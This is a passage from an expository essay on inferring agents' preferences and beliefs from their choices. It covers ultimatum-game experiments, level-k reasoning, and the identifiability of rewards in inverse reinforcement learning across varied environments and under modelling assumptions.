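The soft responder acts tough on purpose, and only because someone is watching, whereas the two umbrella carriers act alike by coincidence. In the second game the soft responder no longer has a reason to pretend, but both types accept the offer of 0.15, so an observer still can't tell them apart.

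In an experiment by Fehr and Fischbacher, people did something like this. Responders played ten ultimatum games over 10 units of money, with a new proposer each time, and stated the smallest amount they would accept. The average minimum was about 3 when proposers could not see how a responder had behaved before, and more than 4 when they could. Of 94 responders, 82% raised their minimum when proposers could see their record, and the rest kept it roughly constant. The pooling is incomplete, but a proposer who sees a responder hold out for 4 can't tell whether that responder would accept 3 in private.

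### What anonymous games can separate

The same experiment helps to separate the two explanations. If anonymity removes all concern for reputation, $F$ is the private minimum and $I$ is the amount by which that minimum rises in public. On that assumption, averaged over many people, $F$ is very roughly 0.3 of the pot and $I$ is a little over 0.1. Both explanations would then be partly right, with dislike of unfairness accounting for more.

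Giving everyone a new partner each time may not remove strategic reasons for rejecting unfair offers. In *Fairness, Public Good, and Emotional Aspects of Punishment Behavior* (Abbink, Sadrieh and Zamir, 2002), proposers could choose only between an equal split and one that gave them 8 units and the responder 2. No pair met twice, so responders could not build a personal reputation. Yet they rejected 40.6% of unequal offers when proposers saw the response at once, and 22.5% when proposers learned only their total earnings at the end. The difference is statistically weak (p = 0.09 on a one-sided test) and had almost disappeared by the last two rounds. It should have lasted if responders simply enjoyed punishing people openly. Abbink and colleagues conclude that some responders were teaching proposers to treat the next responder better. This worked to some extent, as proposers switched to the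 equal split after 44% of rejections but only 11% of acceptances.

The 22.5% is better evidence of a dislike of unfairness, but that dislike could be anger, a wish to punish the proposer or a wish for a more equal outcome. Buskens, Kovacic and colleagues (2023), in *Social preferences trump emotions in human responses to unfair offers*, also withheld feedback until the end, and compared the ultimatum game with a version in which the proposer keeps their share even if the responder rejects the offer. Proposers did not know which version they were in, so they made unfair offers equally often in both. Responders rejected 33.3% of unfair offers in the ordinary game but only 6.5% in the other version, where they reported more anger. Anger alone therefore doesn't explain most of the rejections, although some earlier studies had found similar rejection rates in the two games. The comparison can't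 separate the other two motives, because rejection both punishes the proposer and makes the outcome more equal in the ordinary game, and does neither in the other version. Halevy and Peters, in *Other-Regarding Preferences*, point out that several theories of how people care about others fit the standard results if one chooses suitable preferences and beliefs. They try to separate the theories by changing the rules, for example by setting a minimum offer.

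A more basic objection is that people may not treat an anonymous game as anonymous. On this view, humans evolved in small groups where they kept meeting each other, and they bring habits suited to those groups into the laboratory. Fehr and Henrich (2003), in *Is Strong Reciprocity a Maladaptation?*, reply that people would then behave much the same whether or not they expected to meet again, and they don't. In one experiment on contributing to a shared fund, where members could punish each other, people gave 95% of their money when the group stayed together and between 60% and 70% when it did not. This shows that people notice the difference, though they may not adjust to it fully. Someone who adjusted halfway would also reject fewer offers in private while still rejecting some out of habit.

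Akdeniz and van Veelen (2021), in *The evolution of morality and the role of commitment*, suggest that rejections could also come from an evolved commitment to rejecting low offers. If others can tell that someone has this commitment, they will offer more, even if they meet only once. A misfiring habit, an evolved commitment and a plain dislike of unfairness all lead to rejection and all count towards $F$, so the difference doesn't matter to a proposer in a one-shot game, though it would matter to someone bargaining on the responder's behalf.

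### How many steps ahead

Agents also differ in how many steps they reason through about what each thinks the other will do. In level-$k$ models, a level-0 player ignores the opponent, a level-1 player gives the best reply to a level-0 player, a level-2 player gives the best reply to a level-1 player, and so on.

*Reasoning about Others' Reasoning* (Alaoui and Penta, 2017) uses a game in which two players each name a whole number from 11 to 20 and receive that many tokens. A player who names exactly one less than the opponent earns at least 20 extra tokens, and if both name the same number, each earns 10 extra. Someone who ignores the opponent names 20. A level 1 player expects 20 and names 19, a level 2 player expects 19 and names 18, and so on down to 11, which is the best reply to itself.

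A player who names 18 may be unable to reason any further, or may understand the whole chain but expect the opponent to name 19. If $c$ is the number of steps the player can follow and $b$ is the level they expect from the opponent, the level the observer sees is

$$k = \min(c,\; b + 1).$$

A player who names 18 has $c$ of at least 2 and $b$ of at least 1, and at least one of these is exactly at its minimum, but the choice doesn't reveal which. Against a stronger opponent, only the player who can follow more steps will name a lower number. *Beliefs and endogenous cognitive levels* (Agranov et al., 2012) lists a third unknown, what the player thinks level 0 does. This matters little here, since 19 is also the best reply to an opponent who picks a number at random.

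To separate $c$ from $b$, Alaoui and Penta taught 80 students the full chain of reasoning without telling them how people play. The students then played opponents who had not had the tutorial. If a student had named 18 only because they expected their opponent to name 19, they should still name 18. If they had named 18 because they could reason no further, they should now name a lower number.

The students were divided into two groups by degree subject or by a test score, and they knew which group each opponent came from. Both groups regarded the same one as more sophisticated. After the tutorial, the weaker group's average number fell by 0.85 against its own members and by 1.92 against the stronger group. The stronger group's average fell by 0.71 against its own members but did not change significantly against the weaker group, which suggests that the stronger students had already been reasoning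 as far as they thought useful. Beliefs still mattered after the tutorial, since the stronger group's numbers were on average 1.06 higher against the weaker group than against its own members.

So ability limited many of the players in some pairings, while beliefs about the opponent limited others. This conclusion assumes that the tutorial left those beliefs unchanged. But someone who has just learned a clever argument may overestimate how many others will think of it, which would also lower the number they choose. *Does Level-k Behavior Imply Level-k Thinking?* reports another experiment, which compares games that need different numbers of steps of reasoning instead of teaching the players. It finds that more than half of the level-2 and level-3 players had reached the limit of their ability.

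### Merging models that behave alike

An agent planning among others can't wait until it has identified their models. *A Framework for Sequential Planning in Multi-Agent Settings* (2011) proposes treating the other agents' beliefs, preferences and rationality as part of the state of the world and keeping track of every possibility. The number of possibilities grows quickly. In a standard test problem, two agents face two doors, one hiding a tiger and the other gold, and can listen before opening one. After each action, the other agent may hear any of six combinations of sounds, and each could change its beliefs differently. One model of that agent can therefore become six after one step and 7,776 after five.

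Observational equivalence can help an agent plan around another agent. Zeng and Doshi (2014), in *Exploiting Model Equivalences for Solving Interactive Dynamic Influence Diagrams*, merge models of the other agent that prescribe the same behaviour after every sequence of observations for the rest of the plan. The planner keeps one model from each group and gives it the group's total probability, so two models with probabilities of 0.3 and 0.2 become one with 0.5. They prove that merging does not change the planner's best plan, because the other agent's goals and beliefs affect the planner only through what that agent does. In a simulation of a drone searching for a fugitive, merging reduced 30 models of the fugitive to 16.

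The proof requires the models to agree in every situation the plan might lead to, so past agreement is not enough. The fairness and reputation models agree about all the earlier ultimatum games, but a proposer who merged them would lose the distinction needed for the one-shot game. Merging is also unsafe if the planner cares about the other agent's welfare, as the self-driving car does when it chooses its driver's route.

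Zeng and Doshi also try merging models that predict the same next action, even if their later predictions differ. This leaves at most one group per action, but it is usually an approximation, because the differences may matter later in the plan. It stays exact if the chances of a group turning into each later model do not depend on the state of the world. In the tiger problem they did, and the planner allowed for the other agent opening the right-hand door, listening once and then opening a door again, which none of the original models would have predicted. For the drone, planning eight steps ahead on the larger map took 42 minutes with this method and more than 11 hours with an approximate version of merging by complete behaviour. But in six-step plans, the drone received only about 60% as much reward with the faster method.

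## Observing the agent in varied environments

Anonymous ultimatum games and opponents of different ability helped to distinguish between models because they changed people's situations but presumably not their goals. The same approach works for an agent that plans ahead, and in that case we can work out mathematically how much each change reveals.

In the retirement example, both agents go from A to B equally often until something blocks the way. Suppose an observer sees an agent go 55% of the time before that change and 73% of the time after it. The first figure leaves $h(A)$ and $h(B)$ undetermined. Shaping changes the reward for staying by $0.5\,h(A) - h(A)$ and the reward for going by $0.5\,h(B) - h(A)$, so it changes the gap between the two rewards by

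$$0.5\left[h(B) - h(A)\right].$$

When both actions lead back to A, the choice depends only on this gap, and a frequency of 73% means the gap is 1. A shaped reward function therefore fits both policies only if $h(A) = h(B)$. Shaping then changes all three rewards by the same amount, so only a constant remains unknown. The observer can now say that the agent likes the party and finds a step of retirement as good as a step of work.

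### When two environments are enough

Cao and colleagues prove that this works for softmax agents in general. Take two environments with the same states and actions but different transition probabilities, $p$ and $\tilde p$, or different discount factors, $\beta$ and $\tilde\beta$. A change to the reward function escapes notice in both only if it is potential shaping in both, perhaps with different functions $h$ and $\tilde h$:

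$$\beta \sum_{s'} p(s' \mid s, a)\, h(s') - h(s) = \tilde\beta \sum_{s'} \tilde p(s' \mid s, a)\, \tilde h(s') - \tilde h(s) \quad \text{for all } s, a.$$

They call the pair value-distinguishing if this equation forces $h$ or $\tilde h$ to be constant. Adding a constant is then the only change to the rewards that leaves both policies the same, so the two policies determine the reward function up to a constant, provided some reward function fits both.

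That exception lets an observer use two policies to test the assumption that the agent has a fixed reward function. A single softmax policy can never refute this assumption, because the log-policy reward always fits. With 18 states and five actions, two policies supply 144 independent probabilities, while the reward function has only 89 unknowns, setting aside the constant. If no reward function reproduces all 144 probabilities, either the agent's goals changed or it doesn't choose in the way the observer assumed.

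The definition is awkward to check, so Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022), in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, turned it into a calculation. Let $T_a$ and $\tilde T_a$ be the tables of transition probabilities for action $a$ in the two environments, and let $n$ be the number of states. The observer can identify the reward function up to a constant if and only if

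$$\text{rank} \begin{pmatrix} I - \beta T_{a_1} & I - \tilde\beta \tilde T_{a_1} \\ \vdots & \vdots \\ I - \beta T_{a_k} & I - \tilde\beta \tilde T_{a_k} \end{pmatrix} = 2n - 1.$$

The matrix has $2n$ columns, one for the value of each state in each environment. The condition requires a rank of $2n - 1$, one less than the number of columns, because the constant can't be determined. In all 100 randomly generated pairs of environments with 18 states and five actions, the rank was 35, as required.

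Reward functions are harder to identify in real environments than in random ones, because real environments often contain something the agent can't influence, such as the weather or the stock market. Rolland and colleagues prove that if part of the state changes independently of everything else, including the agent's actions, then no number of environments is enough to identify the reward function. For example, the umbrella carriers' choices may reveal how much they dislike getting wet, but not how much they enjoy a sunny day for its own sake, since nothing they do affects the sun. We don't need to know how much they enjoy the sun to predict when they will carry umbrellas, but an assistant deciding whether to move someone to a sunnier city would need to know it.

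An observer who only wants to predict the agent's behavior in a third environment does not need to identify the reward function fully. The first two environments are enough if watching the agent in the third would rule out no further reward functions, and Rolland and colleagues give a similar rank condition for this. They tested it on a model of a firm that decides how much to invest while outside factors make its productivity fluctuate. Two environments with different amounts of fluctuation gave a rank of 552, below the 799 needed for full identification. The recovered reward function still gave the right policy in a third environment where the fluctuations were at least 15 times as large.

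### Agents who differ in patience

The environments can have the same transition probabilities if they differ in the discount factor. Suppose the two retirement agents keep their rewards but have a discount factor of 0.8 instead of 0.5. The agent who likes the party now goes only 34% of the time, since staying leaves the option of going later. The one who likes retirement goes 77% of the time, because the years of retirement now count for more.

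When two agents share a reward function and an environment but have different discount factors, the rank condition of Rolland and colleagues requires only that the available actions differ enough in where they lead. In a 100-state grid, varying the discount factor alone was enough to recover the reward function up to a constant.

Observing an agent at two discount factors can also be enough to predict its behaviour at any third, which an assistant would need to do to correct someone's impatience. Rolland and colleagues prove this for environments in which the order of moves doesn't matter for at least one action. For example, going up and then right leads to the same place as going right and then up. The result also held in their grid, where the edges break this rule slightly.

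Such agents are hard to find. One person seldom has two known discount factors, and a patient person and an impatient one may well want different things. Changing environments are easier to find. Rolland and colleagues suggest watching a single agent adapt as its environment changes, which happens all the time in economics and finance.

### Choosing what the agent faces

An agent that never makes mistakes reveals less than a softmax agent, so the observer needs more than two environments and has to choose them well. Amin and Singh show how to choose them when the observer can design any environment on a fixed set of states.

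Their method begins by finding the best and worst states. The observer pairs the states up and lets the agent either remain in its state or move to the partner state, which shows which of the two it prefers. One environment can hold all the pairs at once, so each round halves the list of candidates. In every other state, the agent then chooses between remaining there and taking a gamble that leads to the worst state with probability $\alpha$ and to the best with probability $1 - \alpha$. The observer repeatedly halves the range of possible values of $\alpha$ to find the one at which the agent is indifferent, again for all the states at once. With $d$ states and a tolerance of $\varepsilon$, the number of environments grows only as $\log(d/\varepsilon)$. A thousand states and a tolerance of 0.001 require about 30 environments. The constant and the scale remain unknown, and the method assumes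 that the agent isn't indifferent to everything.

No experimenter has that much control. Someone studying an animal in a maze can move the walls but can't make a step to the left take the animal to the opposite corner. For an observer with a fixed list of environments, Amin and Singh propose choosing the one guaranteed to eliminate the largest volume of remaining reward functions, whatever the agent does. They prove that this needs only a logarithmic factor more experiments than the best possible strategy. Their example is an agent that always takes the shortest path to one square of a maze and passes through another on the way. Moving the walls can show whether the second square also attracts it, and how long a detour it would make for each. In simulated mazes where the highest reward was 10, even the best method they tried that used only one maze had an average error above 5.

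Amin, Jiang and Singh (2017), in *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, consider a learner that acts on a person's behalf in a series of tasks. The person's reward in each task is the sum of a known part, such as credit for parking the car, and an unknown part that never changes, such as courtesy to other drivers. If the learner can choose the tasks, it can adjust the known part until the person's choice changes, which shows how much the unknown part counted toward that choice. The number of demonstrations needed to estimate the unknown part to within $\varepsilon$ then grows as $\log(1/\varepsilon)$ and doesn't depend on the number of states, because the learner can test all the states in parallel.

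If someone else chooses the tasks, the learner may never identify the reward function, because it might face the same task forever. In that case it doesn't need to. The learner proposes a policy for each task, and the person demonstrates a better one only if the proposal falls short by more than $\varepsilon$. Amin and colleagues prove that with $d$ unknown rewards this happens at most

$$2d(d+1)\,\log\frac{4\sqrt{d}}{\varepsilon}$$

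times, however many tasks there are and however awkward their order. The learner keeps an ellipsoid of candidate reward functions and acts on the one at its centre. Each demonstration shows that the true one lies in a particular half, and the learner draws a smaller ellipsoid around that half. With ten unknown rewards and a tolerance of 0.1, the limit is about 1,065 surprises. In the worst case, no method can avoid a number that grows as $d \log(1/\varepsilon)$. The guarantee treats every demonstration as optimal, though, so a learner that follows a mistaken person will learn the mistakes.

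The most recent work, *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Villin, Freihaut and colleagues, 2026), combines active choice of environments with softmax agents and limited data. Its method first cycles through all the available environments to get a rough estimate of the rewards, then picks whichever environment would add the most information in directions where the estimate is still poor. An environment is informative about a change to the rewards if that change would alter the agent's policy there. After $n$ rounds, the worst loss from acting on the estimate in any of the available environments shrinks roughly in proportion to $1/n$, and this rate doesn't depend on the number of environments. In experiments, the method needed up to five times fewer demonstrations than the alternatives. It assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of known features.

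### Learning beliefs by varying the goals

An observer who can set the agent's goals can use its choices to work out what it has learned about its environment. For example, suppose a program controls a lever that pays out with an unknown probability $p$. The observer asks it either to press a red button and then win at most $k$ of 50 pulls, or to press a green button and then win more than $k$. The program can't affect the payouts, so a competent one presses the button that gives it the better chance of success. If $p$ is 0.3, it presses green for every $k$ up to 14 and red from 15 onwards. By asking about each $k$ in turn, the observer can learn without watching any pulls that $p$ is close to 15/50.

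Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, prove that such questions can recover every transition probability from the policy of a sufficiently general agent. They assume an environment with finitely many states and at least two actions, in which the agent can get from any state to any other and the transition probabilities never change. The agent sees the full state and doesn't randomise. For every goal made up of at most $n$ successive sub-goals, it must succeed with at least $1 - \delta$ times the highest possible probability. The error of the estimate $\hat p$ is then at most

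$$|\hat p - p| \le \sqrt{\frac{2p(1-p)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}.$$

The request to pull the lever 50 times has 101 sub-goals, one for the button and two for each pull. With $p = 0.3$ and $\delta = 0.1$, the error is at most 0.07. For a transition with probability 0.001, the bound is nearly five times the probability, so a competent agent may know almost nothing about rare events. Richens and colleagues also show that if an agent is competent only at goals about the next step, its policy need not reveal anything about the transition probabilities.

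The competence requirement is demanding, and the agents trained in a random environment with 20 states didn't meet it. Every agent failed completely at some goals. The average error still shrank at about the rate the theorem would suggest, as the agents learned to handle longer goals.

*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the result to agents that randomise and to environments they can't fully see. For agents that randomise, $\delta$ has to be below one half, because an agent that chose its button by tossing a coin would achieve at least half the best possible success rate on every such question while revealing nothing about the odds. Allowing randomness also loosens the bound, which rises from 0.07 to 0.11 in the lever example.

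These theorems recover the true probabilities, because an agent that succeeds must have estimated them roughly correctly. Someone studying beliefs also wants to identify mistaken ones. Richens and colleagues point out that the same method recovers the agent's own model if one assumes that its plans are nearly optimal according to that model. This is an assumption about rationality. The method also requires the agent to adopt the goals it is given. An observer can give many programs a goal, but the wife who considered insurance on her husband's recovery already had her own.

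Some beliefs stay hidden even when the agent is observed in varied environments. If two features of the environment always change in the same step, an agent can achieve every goal without knowing which causes the other. Observers then can't infer from its policy what it believes about the cause. That belief may still determine what the agent does when someone intervenes from outside, as in the example of the medical AI and the second drug.

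### Environments that are too similar

If the way to B is blocked on only 1% of attempts, the rank condition still holds, so unlimited data would identify the rewards up to a constant. The last column of the table gives how many choices it takes for the gap between the two agents to reach two standard errors.

| Second condition | Likes the party | Likes retirement | Choices needed |
|---|---|---|---|
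| Way to B always blocked | 73% | 27% | 4 |
| Discount factor of 0.8 | 34% | 77% | 5 |
| Way to B blocked on 1% of attempts | 55.1% | 54.8% | About 97,000 |

This is weak identification, and it can produce serious errors. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2024), in *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, construct two environments that satisfy the rank condition but give the agent almost no influence over where it goes. The exact opposite of the true reward function fits one of them perfectly and the other almost perfectly. In a third environment, where the agent's actions do matter, a policy based on this opposite reward performs very badly.

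They replace the yes-or-no condition with an angle $\theta$ between the sets of reward changes that each environment hides. If the recovered reward function fits both environments to within $\hat\varepsilon$, the loss in any other environment is at most proportional to

$$\frac{\hat\varepsilon}{\sin^2(\theta/2)},$$

so halving a small angle roughly quadruples the bound. In a grid where one agent faced a north wind and the other an east wind, stronger winds increased the angle and the rewards transferred better. The constant in the bound can be enormous for softmax agents. With a discount factor of 0.9 and rewards as large as the noise scale, one factor alone is about 485 million. The guarantee is therefore more useful for comparing pairs of environments than for predicting the size of a loss.

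Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour also prove that a reward function learned in a single environment transfers to sufficiently similar ones. This is compatible with Skalse and Abate's negative result about small differences between environments, because that result relies on very large rewards, and Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour limit how large rewards can be.

Observers usually have to estimate the transition probabilities too, and errors in these estimates can make a useless pair of environments look informative. Two sets of estimates from the same environment will differ slightly by chance, which may be enough to pass the rank test. Rolland and colleagues therefore require the matrix to pass by a margin that grows with the estimation error.

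Hao, van der Laan and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Transfer from Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, study how errors in rewards estimated in one environment affect plans made for another. The obvious method treats the estimated rewards as exact, so their errors carry over into the new plan. Solving for the rewards and the new plan together removes the main part of this effect, and tests in a simulator of sepsis treatment supported the theory. But with only one source environment, the analyst still has to choose among the equivalent reward functions by fixing some of the rewards in advance. Hao and colleagues take that choice as given. If it is wrong, as when an economist wrongly assumes that a firm's scrap value is zero, a better estimator makes the result more precise but does not correct the error.

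### Changed goals and reversed goals

All these methods assume that the agent wants the same things in every environment. But a farewell party may be much less fun if the guest of honour has to be back at work the next morning. Suppose that blocking the way to B lowers the party's reward from 1 to −1 for the agent who liked it. This agent will now go 27% of the time, and an observer who assumes fixed goals will conclude that it liked retirement all along, which fits both policies perfectly. Watching the same agent with a discount factor of 0.8 and the way open would reveal the error, since the agent would go 34% of the time and not the 77% that the observer would predict. Each environment beyond the minimum therefore tests whether the goals stayed fixed.

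Some changes in goals follow a pattern that an observer can learn. A robot that has to fetch something and then deliver it has different goals before and after the pickup. In *Active Reward Machine Inference From Raw State Trajectories*, Shehab, Aspeel and Ozay (2026) infer these stages from how the agent's policy depends on where it has been. If there are $n$ states and at most $u$ stages, histories of length $nu^2$ are enough to recover a description that fits the agent's behaviour after histories of any length. For ten states and three stages, that is 90 steps. Other descriptions may still fit equally well.

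Varying the environment also can't show whether the agent is pursuing its goals or working against them, because negating both the planner and the reward function leaves the predicted behavior unchanged in every environment. If an agent always chose what it liked least, Amin and Singh's procedure would still run without a problem. It would identify the worst state as the best and measure every other reward accurately, but on a reversed scale.

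## Assumptions that select one model

Most observers can't move the walls of a maze or watch the same agent at two levels of patience. They have one record from one environment, and to get a single reward function from it, they assume whatever they can't measure. The retirement example shows what each assumption does. The agent who likes the party gets a reward of 0 for staying at work, 1 for going and 0 for each step of retirement. With a discount factor of 0.5 and a noise scale of 1, it goes 55% of the time.

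### One known action in each state

The standard device in economics is to take the reward of one action in each state as given. Kang sets out the proof, due to Magnac and Thesmar, that this is enough if the observer also knows the transition probabilities, the discount factor and the form of the noise. Call the chosen action $a_s$. For a softmax agent,

$$V(s) = r(s, a_s) + \beta \sum_{s'} p(s' \mid s, a_s)\, V(s') - \sigma \log \pi(a_s \mid s).$$

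The state values are the only unknowns in these equations, which have exactly one solution. The log-odds then give the value of every other action, and subtracting the discounted value of what follows gives that action's reward.

In the example, the observer takes the rewards for staying and for being retired as given. The third then follows from the equation that every fitting reward function satisfies:

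$$r_{\text{go}} = 1 + 2r_{\text{stay}} - r_B.$$

An observer who sets both known rewards to 0 correctly infers that the reward for going is 1. If the observer instead reasons that nobody likes work and sets the reward for staying to −1, the formula gives −1 for going, and the observer concludes that the agent dislikes the party. These rewards still fit the agent's choices perfectly, because they also imply that the agent goes 55% of the time.

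An error of 1 about staying becomes an error of 2 about going because an agent that stays can stay again, and the observer repeats the mistake at every later step. In general, the error grows by a factor of $1/(1-\beta)$, which is 20 for an agent with a discount factor $\beta$ of 0.95.

Kang calls the assumption a normalisation, not a restriction, while Rawat and Rust call it "far from innocuous". Both descriptions are correct. Any softmax policy fits whatever value the observer chooses, so the assumption rules out no behaviour, but the observer also can't tell from behaviour that the value is wrong. A wrong value is harmless if it is off by the same amount in every state. For example, setting both known rewards to −1 gives a reward of 0 for going, which only lowers every reward by 1.

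The assumption that an action's reward is known is more plausible for some actions than for others. In the bus example, the known action is replacing the engine, and the company can look up what an engine costs. Rawat and Rust describe a study by Lee and colleagues (2026) of people who read fiction in instalments. There, the known action is to stop reading, which is assumed to give a reward of 0 from then on. This is plausible, but it requires that whatever readers do instead is equally attractive whichever chapter they stop at.

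### Simple rewards and known patience

A researcher can instead assume that the reward function depends on only a few parameters. For a bus company, these might be the price of a new engine and a maintenance cost that rises in proportion to mileage. With ten mileage levels, the policy has ten probabilities, from which the researcher must determine only two unknowns. The data can therefore contradict this assumption, but not the assumption of a known action. A reward built from a few features is also easier to interpret and apply to new cases.

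A simple form can fit well and still be wrong. Suppose the observer assumes that rewards depend only on the state, so that staying and going earn the same. The observer would then conclude from the retirement data that being retired is better than working by exactly 1 and that the party is worth nothing extra. Adversarial inverse reinforcement learning, a machine-learning method from 2018, comes with a guarantee that it recovers the true reward up to a constant, but the guarantee holds only when rewards depend only on the state and each action's outcome is certain. Rawat and Rust point out that economic problems seldom meet either condition, since people usually care about what they do as well as where they end up.

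Researchers also often treat the discount factor as known. For a firm, the interest rate is a natural guess. If the observer of the retirement agent assumes a discount factor of 0.9 instead of 0.5, and correctly sets the rewards for staying and retirement to 0, they will infer that the party is worth 7.39. A patient agent loses little by putting the party off, so only a very good party would explain why the agent goes so often.

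All these observers reproduce the agent's behaviour exactly, but they disagree about what it will do if going leads back to work:

| What the observer assumes | Staying | Going | Each step retired | Goes, as observed | Goes, if the way is blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The truth | 0 | 1 | 0 | 55% | 73% |
| Staying is worth −1 | −1 | −1 | 0 | 55% | 50% |
| Staying is worth 1 | 1 | 3 | 0 | 55% | 88% |
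| Rewards depend only on the state | 0 | 0 | 1 | 55% | 50% |
| The discount factor is 0.9 | 0 | 7.39 | 0 | 55% | 99.9% |
| The noise scale is 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 55% | 73% |

Rawat and Rust cite a proof by Abbring and Daljord (2020) that certain restrictions on rewards identify the discount factor, provided the agent's beliefs are accurate. For example, if two states offer the same immediate rewards but different prospects, any difference in behaviour between them must come from concern for the future. However, psychological evidence suggests that people don't have a single discount factor.

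### The shape of the noise

As the last row of the table shows, a wrong noise scale only rescales all the rewards. Assuming the wrong *form* of noise is a more serious error. Economists usually assume that the temporary influences on an agent's choices are independent from one step to the next and follow an extreme-value distribution, which produces the softmax formula. Rawat and Rust acknowledge that both assumptions are restrictive and that economists make them largely to simplify the computation.

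Suppose a person follows the softmax rule with a noise scale of 1 but picks at random between two options a tenth of the time, perhaps when distracted. If one option is better by 5, they will choose it 94.4% of the time, and an observer who doesn't know about these random choices will infer a difference of 2.8. If the option is better by 10, they will choose it 95% of the time, and the observer will infer 2.9. So the observer can barely distinguish a strong preference from one twice as strong. An assistant that relied on these estimates would choose a certain gain of 5 over a 60% chance of a gain of 10, although the gamble is worth 6 to the person.

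The assumption that noise is independent from one choice to the next can also fail. Someone who is ill for a month may turn down party invitations all month, and an observer who treats each refusal as separate evidence will become confident that the person dislikes parties. Simulation methods allow for noise that persists or has another distribution, but they need more computation.

### Accurate beliefs

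Under rational expectations, an agent's beliefs match the true probabilities, so the observer can estimate those beliefs from the record. The assumption is most plausible when the agent has made the same decision many times and cares about the result.

When the assumption of accurate beliefs is false, the observer mistakes false beliefs for preferences. A worker who wrongly expects to be called back from retirement the next day would go 55% of the time if the party were worth only 0.20, since the worker sees no other difference between going and staying. An observer who assumed accurate beliefs would infer that the party was worth 1.

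If the reward is known, researchers can instead use choices to infer an agent's beliefs or reasoning. Professional tennis suits this approach because the players' goals are fairly clear. *Disequilibrium Play in Tennis* (Anderson, Rosen and colleagues, 2024) assumes that a server gets a reward of 1 for winning the service game and 0 for losing it. It examines whether the server aims at the receiver's left, right or body, given the score and the directions of recent serves.

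A known reward is not enough to identify the server's beliefs, because those beliefs cover 324 combinations of score and recent serves. Anderson and colleagues therefore use a formula with 32 parameters for the chance that a serve lands in and the chance that the server then wins the point. They estimate the parameters twice, first using only the outcomes of serves and then also requiring that the estimates make the server's choices close to optimal. They interpret the second set of estimates as the server's beliefs.

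If servers had accurate beliefs and played optimally, every direction they used would give them the same chance of winning the game. It did not. For ten pairings of top men on hard courts, the best strategy calculated from actual outcomes raised the server's chances every time:

| Server and receiver | Chance of winning the game with actual strategy | With the best strategy | With the best strategy for a server who plans only the current point |
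|---|---|---|---|
| Nadal to Djokovic | 71% | 92% | 92% |
| Djokovic to Nadal | 85% | 94% | 93% |
| Federer to Djokovic | 82% | 88% | 87% |
| Murray to Djokovic | 72% | 87% | 86% |

Small advantages on each point add up over a game, which is why the gains look so large for players of this standard. A server who wins 55% of points instead of 50% wins 62% of games instead of 50%. The last column is the main reason to blame beliefs rather than poor planning, because it shows that a server with accurate beliefs would lose almost nothing by looking no further than the current point. Some of the inferred beliefs are very pessimistic. If Murray planned whole games, his serves to Djokovic would make sense only if he expected to win 58% of those points, but he won 72%.

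The analysis partly assumes this conclusion. Every version of the model assumes that servers do nearly as well as they can given their beliefs, which leaves few explanations for their mistakes other than wrong beliefs. Anderson and colleagues also calculate the gains with the receiver's behaviour held fixed, although they expect receivers to adapt. They have no explanation for why players with so much at stake would hold wrong beliefs.

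Researchers also disagree about whether there is a mistake to explain. In *Expertise, gender, and equilibrium play*, Gauriot, Page and Wooders (2023) examined nearly half a million serves and found that men's win rates were very close to what equilibrium theory predicts. Anderson and colleagues reply that earlier tests looked at single points, where the differences are small and hard to detect.

Even the assumption that the reward is known is open to question. In *Process Utility in High-Stakes Competition*, Dupuy (2026) uses data from the same project to study how much risk players take when serving. Dupuy assumes that players maximise perfectly but lets them care how they win. Of 151 players, 119 appear to value a point won in a rally more than one won with the serve alone, and the estimate is statistically significant for 76 of them. Without this preference, the share of points that players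 win on their serve would be about 0.4 percentage points higher, worth roughly \$33,000 in expected prize money at the US Open. The two studies examine different decisions, so both may be right. But when a server falls short of the best strategy, an observer who assumes a known reward will infer a mistake, while one who assumes perfect maximisation will infer a preference for rallies.

### Adding biases to the model

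Some departures from rationality are regular enough to model directly. Suppose someone signs up on Monday for a run on Saturday, then stays in bed when Saturday comes. Staying in bed gives a reward of 6 on Saturday, and running gives a reward of 10 on Sunday. Ordinary discounting multiplies a reward by a constant factor $\beta$ for each day of delay, so the run is better whenever $10\beta > 6$, whether the person decides on Monday or Saturday. No value of $\beta$ therefore explains both choices.

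Hyperbolic discounting does explain these choices. If a reward $d$ days away has weight $1/(1+d)$, then on Monday staying in bed on Saturday is worth $6/6 = 1$ and the run $10/7 \approx 1.4$. On Saturday staying in bed is worth 6 and the run only 5. An observer who treated this weekly reversal as random noise would conclude that the person was roughly indifferent, while one who allowed for hyperbolic discounting would find that the person values the run considerably more.

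In papers from 2015 and 2016, Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman used Bayesian inference to estimate preferences together with biases such as hyperbolic discounting and short-sighted planning. Others extended the approach to sensitivity to risk and to plans made of smaller plans. But the observer has to list the possible biases in advance, and a bias missing from the list will still look like a preference.

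Shah and colleagues (2019) tried instead to learn the biases from data, representing the planner as a flexible function with many parameters. According to Armstrong and Mindermann, the method used two sources of extra information. One was behaviour for which the rewards were already known, which could train the planner before it was used to infer unknown rewards. The other was an assumption that the planner is close to noisily rational. Training began with a noisily rational planner and adjusted it to fit the behaviour of a systematically irrational agent. Armstrong and Mindermann thought this a promising first try, but according to Skalse and Abate, Shah and colleagues concluded that learning the planner was significantly difficult in practice.

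Both sources of information still require assumptions. To train on known rewards, somebody must know the agent's rewards in some tasks, and the agent's biases must be the same in the new task. When training starts from a rational planner, many pairs of planner and reward function still fit equally well, and the starting point largely determines which pair training finds.

More recent methods also avoid listing the biases. *Supervised Reward Inference* maps behaviour to goals without a separate model of the planner, and Kim and colleagues assume only a limit on how badly each person performs.

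### Normative assumptions

A simplicity prior can't distinguish between these pairs, so Armstrong and Mindermann propose looking for a small set of normative assumptions and inferring the rest from data. Rational expectations, softmax choice and state-independent utility all serve as normative assumptions when an observer uses them to infer what someone wants, though economists seldom describe them that way.

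Their example is a poker hand. Alice holds two kings, and the cards on the table give her a full house that only a pair of tens could beat. Bob has been betting confidently. Alice calls. She may want the money and judge from the cards that she will probably win. Or she may want to flatter Bob by losing to him, and judge from his confidence that he has the tens. The two reward functions are exact opposites, but both fit her call.

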